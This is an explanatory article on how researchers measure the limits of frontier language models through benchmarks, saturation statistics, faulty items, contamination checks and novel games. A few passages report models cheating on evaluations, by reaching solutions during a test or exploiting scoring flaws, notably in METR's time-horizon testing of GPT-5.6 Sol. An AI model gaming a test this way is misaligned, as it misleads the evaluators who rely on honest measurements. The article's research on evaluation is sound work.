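# How researchers find the capability limits of frontier language models: riddles, novel games and long tasks

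## What it means to find a model's limit

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and replies with text. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and operate other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

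Developers don't program a model's abilities individually, so researchers can't work out what it can do from its design. Instead, they give it tasks, and they find its limits by looking for tasks it fails. Finding a model's limits is harder than showing what it can do, because it can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

### How a test works

The simplest test consists of a prompt, the model's answer and a rule for scoring the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models.

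A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics, on which random guessing earns about 25%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be noise. MMLU has reached saturation, meaning the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Newer tests are saturating too. In September 2026 the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from its index for this reason, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada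 liderlik yarışı*.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, and computer programs are nearly as easy because the tester can run them. For an essay or a market analysis, the tester needs a human judge or another language model with a written marking scheme. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes the trade-offs. Automatic checks are cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Model judges can grade open-ended work, but their scores vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

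Many current tests concern agents, meaning models that act over many steps. A model alone only produces text. To repair a program or book a flight, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools and memory. The harness runs each command the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for its next step, perhaps hundreds of times, so a test score reflects both the model and the harness. The grader should check the outcome as well as what the model wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

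A raw score also needs a comparison, because 10% could be dismal or superb depending on the items. Testers therefore collect a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task under comparable conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit whose puzzles require the solver to work out a hidden rule from a few examples, gave its ARC-AGI-2 test to 400 people. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, gives their average score as 66% in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. A model that scored 50% would be doing worse than the average person tested.

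### A boundary with conditions attached

A capability limit is the point beyond which a model can no longer do a kind of task at a stated reliability, with a stated budget and harness. The claim that "the model can't do this" has no definite meaning unless it specifies these conditions, the model version and the date.

A model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it succeeds on a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which testers write as pass@k. The chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*, written pass^k. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. The same model would therefore be reliable enough for a mathematician who can check three attempted proofs and keep the good one, but not for an office that needs three payments to go out correctly.

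ShellBench, a benchmark from late 2026, has agents attempt everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, three times each under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, completed all three runs on fewer than half the tasks.

ShellBench also shows how much the harness matters. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model generally made more difference than the choice of harness, but a tester who used only one harness would not have seen that the winner depended on it.

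A test's budget is the computing, time and attempts that the tester allows. Most frontier models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. Higher settings cost more but generally improve results, and the gain can be especially large in advanced mathematics, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. A failure at a low setting may therefore reflect the tester's budget rather than the model's capability.

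A limit also depends on when it was measured. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, and has human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The newer models also ran in stronger harnesses, so the rise reflects progress in both models and harnesses. Other limits have disappeared. When the ARC Prize Foundation previewed the games in ARC-AGI-3, no AI system could finish a level, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

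### Successes and failures as evidence

A success gives a lower bound on a model's ability. It shows that the model can solve that problem at least some of the time, even if later attempts fail.

This inference can go wrong in two ways. The first is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. The model may then recite from memory an answer that it could not have worked out. The second is cheating. Evaluators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish cases where a model gains access to the solution during the test from cases where it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

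When a model cheats on a test, the estimate of its limit can depend heavily on how researchers score the cheating. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a research group in Berkeley, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, and this gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the range that the tasks can measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

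Failures are even weaker evidence, because a failure gives an upper bound on ability only if the elicitation was good and the test was sound. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a test through prompts, tools, budget and harness. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that researchers have repeatedly drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Elicitation can also make a model look stronger than it is, because a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score on the test items rises has partly fitted the prompt to those items. The International Network therefore advises testers to tune on one set of items and report results on another.

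Anthropic's engineers warn that when a frontier model scores zero over a hundred attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. They cite an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, which found instructions that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the grader looked for it in one particular place. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the test marked it as a failure.

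Sometimes a question never reaches the model under test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the prompts that the filters caught. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), so an evaluator who did not search the logs would have attributed Opus's mistakes to Fable.

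Even with a sound test and good elicitation, it takes many failures to establish a limit. If a model's true success rate is at least *p*₀, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is at most (1 − *p*₀)^*n*. Ruling out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence therefore takes 29 straight failures. Ruling out 1% or more takes 299, and few people run the same task that many times. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop tests of this kind, including a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. They also apply the tests to published results and find that several widely cited reports of a missing capability rest on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

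Every further failure tightens the statistical bound, but as Anthropic's warning implies, a faulty task would also produce a long unbroken run of failures. More trials cannot show whether the model or the task is at fault. A reference solution, meaning a known correct answer that passes the grader, can help because it proves that the task is possible and that the scoring works.

Researchers also need to see a model fail before they can put an upper bound on its ability. METR's method requires tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't. Lee reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had good evidence that the model was strong but very little evidence of its limit.

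### Why the boundary is uneven

Models don't necessarily fail at the tasks people find hard. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. Yet on routine work at the research group Epoch AI, the same model met only 65% of the marking scheme, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts as a failure. None of six models met the group's standard for its employees in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

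Part of the explanation is probably that mathematical problems have a clearly stated goal. Answers are right or wrong, so a developer can check millions of them automatically and train on the results. In professional work, people often have to work out the goal themselves. Hong and colleagues saw better results on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that called for judgment. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

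In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls the current state of AI "Jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 for an original research paper. The model found a good question and a clever way to answer it with public data, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. An academic would see at once that the paper was too long, but no one would have predicted this problem from a theorem-proving score.

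Benchmarks tend to hide this unevenness. The International Network points out that automatic scoring favours skills that a machine can score. Those are largely the skills that developers can train most easily, so a limit found on one kind of task is weak evidence of a model's limit on another, even one that people find much harder.

### Who looks for limits, and how

Developers look for limits so that they can improve their models. Anthropic advises customers to start with tasks that their agent mostly fails, which gives a team something to improve, and to keep the tasks it has solved to check that performance doesn't get worse. Developers also publish scores to sell models, which is one reason for outsiders to run their own tests. METR estimates how long a task models can complete. Epoch AI runs benchmarks and tracks progress across them. The ARC Prize Foundation looks for problems that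 ordinary people can solve and AI cannot, and Kamradt says in Scientific American that we don't have AGI as long as such problems exist.

Some evaluators look for a model's limits to learn whether it is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and a third evaluator, Frontier Design, examined Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. For these evaluators, underestimating a model is the serious mistake, because a model that seems unable to do harm may only have been tested poorly. METR had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous without a time horizon it could trust. It concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had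 supplied. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't measure the model's limit. OpenAI also had the right to approve the published text, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Official guidance covers part of the method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the scores. Researchers looking for a frontier model's limits need both, because models keep reaching near-maximum scores on existing tests.

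Researchers start with existing scores, which show where models still fail and which benchmarks are no longer informative. They then choose a type of task, such as a riddle, an unfamiliar game or a project that would take a person days, and build items with a scoring rule, a reference solution and a human baseline. They run the model repeatedly on these items and make a serious attempt to elicit its best performance. Afterward, they read the records of the failures to see whether the model, the harness or the test was at fault. They report whatever limit remains after excluding failures caused by the harness or the test, together with the model version, date, harness, budget and success rate.

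## Why a nearly solved public benchmark shows little

A benchmark score near the maximum gives a poor estimate of a model's ability. Easy items provide little information about a strong model, and the few items it still fails are often faulty. This makes existing scores less useful for finding a model's limits, even though they are free and cover hundreds of models, because strong models get close to full marks on many of the best-known benchmarks.

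### The ceiling effect

Exam designers knew this problem long before language models existed, because an exam that everyone passes can't pick out the best student. One standard way to describe it is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*, and it sets the chance of a correct answer at

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

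In the Rasch model, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Statisticians measure how much one answer reveals about ability by squaring the rate at which the probability of success, *p*, rises with ability, *θ*, and dividing by the variance of the answer. This measure is called the item's information. In the Rasch model the rate and the variance both equal *p*(1 − *p*), so the information does too.

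An item that a model solves half the time gives 0.25 units of information about the model's ability. An item that it solves 97% of the time gives 0.029, about a ninth as much, because the tester was already nearly sure the model would solve it.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With 200 items, the standard error on the Rasch scale is 0.14 at a 50% success rate and 0.41 at 97%. At 97%, it would take about 1,700 items to reduce the error to 0.14.

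As scores approach 100%, the gaps between models shrink faster than the standard error of each score. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 200 items is 3.5 points at a score of 50% and 1.8 points at 93%. Suppose one model is half a unit more able than another. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one should score about 62%, a gap of three and a half standard errors. If the weaker model scores 93%, the stronger one should score 95.6%, a gap of less than one and a half standard errors.

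GPQA Diamond is a set of about 200 graduate-level science questions. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it listed scores for six models from three companies, ranging from 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 96.0% for Astra. The standard error of the difference between two of these scores is about 2.3 points, larger than that of either score alone, so even the 3.4-point gap between the top and bottom models could be due to chance.

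Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA by 1.6 points, or about three questions. The same announcement lists scores of 19.1% for Flash and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. The two tests call for different skills, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody could have predicted a gap that size from the GPQA scores.

This calculation somewhat understates the benchmark's ability to distinguish between models. The models all answer the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison can detect a smaller gap if the stronger model gets right nearly everything that the weaker one does. Averaging several runs also helps, but it only reduces the variation between a model's runs, not the uncertainty from using these 200 questions rather than another 200. However, OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting, and picking the highest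 of several noisy scores inflates the result slightly.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. It estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's general capability to within 0.75 points on a scale built by Epoch AI, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. The post cautions that its assumption about noise fits badly near the extremes, where real scores vary less, so the 4-point figure is probably too high. For a given number of questions, varying their difficulty lets a benchmark measure a wider range of ability, but less precisely.

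### Faulty items and false ceilings

As with MMLU, the highest score a perfect model could get is often below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for a fraction *e* of the items, a perfect model scores about 1 − *e*. Coding benchmarks have the same problem when their tests fail correct programs.

As models improve, faulty tasks make up a growing share of their failures. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and 80 are faulty because no correct solution can pass them. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 290 in total, 28% of them faulty. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails 101, 79% of them faulty, so most of its failures come from errors in the benchmark rather than limits of the model.

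SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 older tasks for unfairness, with three reviewers for each. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, the company wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

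OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so the tests crash on a correct fix that uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

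The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks the auditors chose, not to the whole benchmark. They chose tasks that a model kept failing, and faulty tasks are more common among those. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover 362 of the 500. If no legitimate solution could pass any of the 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the leading model had already scored 80.9%.

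Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added the parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that fixes had leaked into the training data, though it doesn't show how much the leak raised scores. Leaked answers raise a score and faulty tests lower it, so the 80.9% could be too high or too low. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

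Frontier models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Its automated pipeline had flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers had counted 249.

If 34% of the tasks are broken, as the engineers' count suggests, at least 14 points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. So models probably also met some requirements that the prompt had left out, either by guessing well or from memory.

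### How FrontierMath filled up

Benchmarks can contain errors even in mathematics, where answers are short and definite. FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI and has published only 12 of the problems. OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

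The final count of flawed problems was higher, at 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI introduced a second version of the benchmark on June 12, with 135 problems corrected and another 12 dropped (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. The errors had apparently affected every model in roughly the same way, so the old benchmark ranked the models decently but overstated how much mathematics was still beyond them.

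Errors in FrontierMath's problems mattered for forecasts of when models would saturate it. In the spring, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gave the best score as 50% and reported that the benchmark's makers expected saturation in the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the old version's error rate at 43% for Tiers 1–3, the easier part, and rescales old scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. A raw 50% then becomes 88%. The adjustment is crude because it assumes that no model ever got credit on a faulty problem, but it shows that models may have had much less room to improve than the raw score suggested. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version.

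Models went from solving almost none of Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath, to solving almost all of it in about fourteen months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, or one problem out of 48, although technical errors affected eight of its attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 19%, give or take 6 points. In the same month, Epoch raised the limit on how much text models could use tenfold because they kept reaching it. In January 2026 it corrected one problem and the grading of another, which changed several scores.

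Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June revision left 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

The scores of 2% and 97.6% aren't directly comparable, because the budget grew and the problems changed between them. But the corrections to the problems can explain only part of the rise. About 40% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors, so a perfect mathematician could still have scored around 60%, while the model scored 2% in July 2025.

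At the top of the scale, even a large lead is hard to establish. Astra's 40 correct answers out of 41 give a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99.9%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 out of 41. In the best case for Astra, it solved everything Fable did plus four more. But if the two models were equally able, four problems that only one of them solved would still all go to the same model one time in eight. It would be surprising if Astra's lead were pure luck, given its other results in mathematics, but Tier 4 alone can't rule that out.

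The one remaining failure can't show where Astra's limit is either, so Epoch AI needed harder problems. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

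Astra's limit in mathematics, as of September 2026, therefore lay in the wide gap between Tier 4 and these problems. Some of the difficulty comes from the format. When mathematicians had an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem translated into Lean, the 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code. The four zeros also show a floor effect, the counterpart of the ceiling effect. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is as small near 0% as it is near 100%, so a benchmark that no model can solve is as poor a basis for ranking models as one that every model can solve.

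### Linking easy tests to hard ones

One way around a short scale is to join several scales together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the slope, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability. This equation is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Epoch estimates all three together from the published scores.

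Models can be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but if a 2024 model was tested on some of the benchmarks used for each, its scores show how much harder the newer benchmarks are, and all three models can go on one scale. Epoch fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between values are meaningful.

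The slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. ARC-AGI and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. On ARC-AGI's curve, raising a score from 50% to 54% takes less than one ECI point, but raising it from 95% to 99% takes about eight. A small error in a score near the ceiling therefore causes a large error in estimated capability.

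For the same reason, the index can't measure capability beyond the level its hardest tests can detect. If a model got full marks on everything, any sufficiently high value of *C* would fit the data about equally well, so the scores would set a minimum for the model's capability but no maximum. Epoch guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

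The estimates are less certain for higher-scoring models. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's 2024 model o1 a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and Claude Fable 5 an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Some of the extra width comes from Fable's distance from the two reference models, whose scores have no uncertainty by definition. Still, the wider interval is a reason for caution about the ranking in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

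A single number also hides differences between subjects. Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index works because scores in different subjects tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open whether that reflects one general ability or companies working on every subject at once. It also notes that METR's time-horizon measure, which had tracked the index closely, has also saturated. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that the method inherits most of the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines, including the chance that developers have tuned their models to do well on them.

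### Uses for a saturated test

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks people worry too much about saturation. In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham says that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". Burnham thinks even a benchmark that a model solves completely on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Burnham also points out that a careful benchmark can last. GPQA came out in late 2023 and took about two years to saturate, even though a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering arrived during that time.

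A saturated test can still detect regressions, because a score near the top has room to fall. If an update takes a model from 97% to 90% on 200 items, the drop is almost three standard errors, and the developer should look into it. Epoch AI expects its Erdős problems to remain somewhat useful for this purpose after the solutions become public. If a later model fails a problem that an earlier one solved, the later model is presumably weaker at mathematics.

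Old tests also remain useful for weaker models. A test that is too easy for a frontier model may be about right for a small model that runs on a laptop, in which case each item gives close to the maximum information about the small model's ability. Epoch AI keeps older benchmarks such as MMLU in its index partly for this reason, since a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise.

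In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham argues that the usual kind of benchmark is obsolete for finding the limits of frontier models. Such benchmarks use text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within hours. Designers now have to give up at least one of those features, for example by using images, setting much longer tasks or posing problems that no human has solved.

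A high score still gives a lower bound on a model's ability. Forty correct answers out of 41 is good evidence that Astra can solve most problems like those in Tier 4, which no one could have said of any model in July 2025. But contamination can undermine that bound, and a tester can't rule out contamination when a public benchmark's answers have been online for years.

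## Why skill at a familiar game may be memory

Language models learn from what people write, and people have written about popular games for decades, so a model may start a game with a great deal of knowledge about it. This form of contamination differs from leaked test answers, because a game has no list of answers to leak. A chess player has to find a good move in whatever position comes up, and a card game deals different cards each time. A tester who wants to measure planning or reasoning still has to find out how much of the result comes from prior knowledge of the game.

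### What a model may already know

The more a game repeats from one playthrough to the next, the more a model can rely on memory. The text adventure Zork, from around 1980, is nearly the same every time. Walkthroughs list the commands in order, so a model that remembered one could finish most of the game without solving any puzzles. Pokémon has a fixed map and mostly fixed opponents, and guides describe both, although chance affects the battles. In chess, a model can play well-known openings from memory, but most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded. Slay the Spire, a single-player card game that came out nearly a decade ago, changes the map, the enemies and the cards on offer in every run. A memorised list of moves wouldn't help, but a model may have read a description of every card and plenty of advice about which to take.

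Using this knowledge is legitimate. Human experts read guides too, and a model that plays well because of a guide does play well. But its wins don't show that it could plan equally well in a situation nobody has described. The technology site tbreak reports that GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game from 2007, using screenshots and the player's coordinates. The run lasted almost 24 hours, of which about two were active play, because the game paused while the model decided what to do. Astra clearly stayed on task through a long series of actions. It is less clear whether it worked out the puzzles itself, because players published solutions to all of them years ago.

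A program can also become very good at a game without reading anything. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes an engine that learned Slay the Spire by playing 13.8 million games over about a month on a desktop computer. It started with almost no knowledge of how the game works and ended up winning 90 out of 100 games with one character at the hardest setting, but it can't play anything else. So you can't tell from a win rate alone where a skill came from or how widely it applies.

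### Poor results can mislead too

A model that knows a game well may still lose because it can't read the screen. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six popular games, including Tetris, Super Mario Bros and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The models played with and without a harness that describes the screen in text and records past moves. The paper's 2025 preprint reports that 40% of runs without the harness did no better than random play, even after leaving out models that can't process images. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

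For the grid games, the harness reads the board from the game's data and gives the model a list of coordinates. Some models improved a lot with this help, so their earlier failures came at least partly from poor vision. But a harness can also do some of the work the tester wants to measure. In Super Mario Bros, OpenAI's o3 described the screen for the models that were playing, so their scores partly reflected how well o3 read it.

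Chess has a similar problem. *LLM Chess* (2025) describes a harness in which a model can get the current board and a list of legal moves before it moves. Without the list, the model has to work out which moves are legal as well as choose a good one, and it may lose because it failed to track where a bishop is. A tester who saw only the result might blame the loss on poor strategy.

A model can also fail a game because it sends a message in the wrong format. This rule applies in the 474 small games that Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) built for *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each game, a model asks questions to discover something hidden, such as a sequence or the shape of a network, and then submits an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate of the seven models, 74.2%, but it also made 316 format errors. If those errors come from the same 2,370 games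 as the success rate, they account for about half of its failures. Nobody knows how many of those games it would have solved without the errors.

### Looking for signs of memory

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test items, usually by looking for long runs of words that appear in both. Developers can do this, but outsiders usually can't, because companies rarely publish their training data. The search also misses translations and paraphrases.

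An outsider can instead compare a model's output with text that was probably in its training data. Fans have published transcripts of Ace Attorney, a courtroom game that *lmgame-Bench* includes. *lmgame-Bench* found that models whose output more closely resembled these transcripts tended to score higher. The link disappeared when the researchers masked the names, reworded the text and required the models to reason explicitly, as one would expect if some models had been reciting. However, the link was clearest in a subset of only six models, and in a sample that small even a correlation of 0.8 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

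Researchers can also give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word has almost certainly seen it, which is why OpenAI took it seriously when models recited fixes from SWE-bench Verified. MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks, also screens for memorised programs. A model that can't complete the item may still have seen it, because it can remember the idea of a solution without the wording.

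lmgame-Bench tried a visual version of this check, shuffling frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros and asking models to put them back in order. A few models did moderately well, but they weren't consistently better at playing the game, so memory of the level probably doesn't explain how the models ranked on it.

A tester can also ask whether the model recognises the game. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed a model screenshots and asked it to name each game and describe how it works. It named all six games in lmgame-Bench and described their mechanics. It named none of the twelve games that the researchers had built themselves, but it still described the mechanics of half of them. It must have inferred those mechanics from the screenshots, because it couldn't have remembered them. A correct description of a familiar game is therefore weak evidence of memory.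 Naming the game is better evidence, but a model that knows what Tetris is may still know little about how to play it well.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using items that appeared after the model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised them, provided that it can't search the web and the developer gives the cutoff date accurately. But a new item may closely resemble an old one. It may also be harder, in which case a lower score would wrongly suggest contamination.

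Researchers can control for differences in difficulty by writing a new test that closely matches a public one. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics. They matched its difficulty to GSM8K's, partly by checking that people solved both sets at similar rates. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The frontier models of the time did about equally well on both.

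Small gaps between twins should be interpreted carefully, because a change of wording alone can lower a score. Fan and colleagues rewrote their abstract games as everyday situations without changing the underlying puzzle. In one, the points of a network became patients who had been in contact. Averaged over five levels of difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, and Claude 4.5's fell from 73.6% to 71.3%. Both versions were new, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the drop. Wording alone could therefore explain why a model scores three points lower on a twin of a public benchmark.

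### Changing the rules

A stronger check is to change a rule so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In base nine, 5 + 5 is 11, and a model that answers 10 is giving the familiar base-ten answer. Wu and colleagues used this method on GPT-4 and other 2023 models in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. In one task, the models had to judge whether a series of opening moves in chess was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. They did much worse than they did with ordinary chess. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new setup, since misunderstanding it would also lead to wrong answers.

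A more recent test applies the idea to science. In *SciGame* (2026), models try to discover a law from observations, where the law is either real or an altered version of a real one. Given four observations, nine models solved an average of 58.6% of the tasks based on real historical laws, but none solved any of the altered ones. The paper suggests that familiar laws may keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones.

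Another possible explanation for the zero is that four data points are too few for anyone to work out the formula of an altered law. With a real law, a model only needs the data to recognise a formula it already knows. The zero shows how much the models' success with real laws depended on knowing them, but it doesn't show that the models can't discover a law.

How much models can discover also depends on how they collect data. On a different group of altered laws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 9.7% of the time with preset observations and 16.7% when it chose its own. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3% to 1.4% when it had to choose its own observations.

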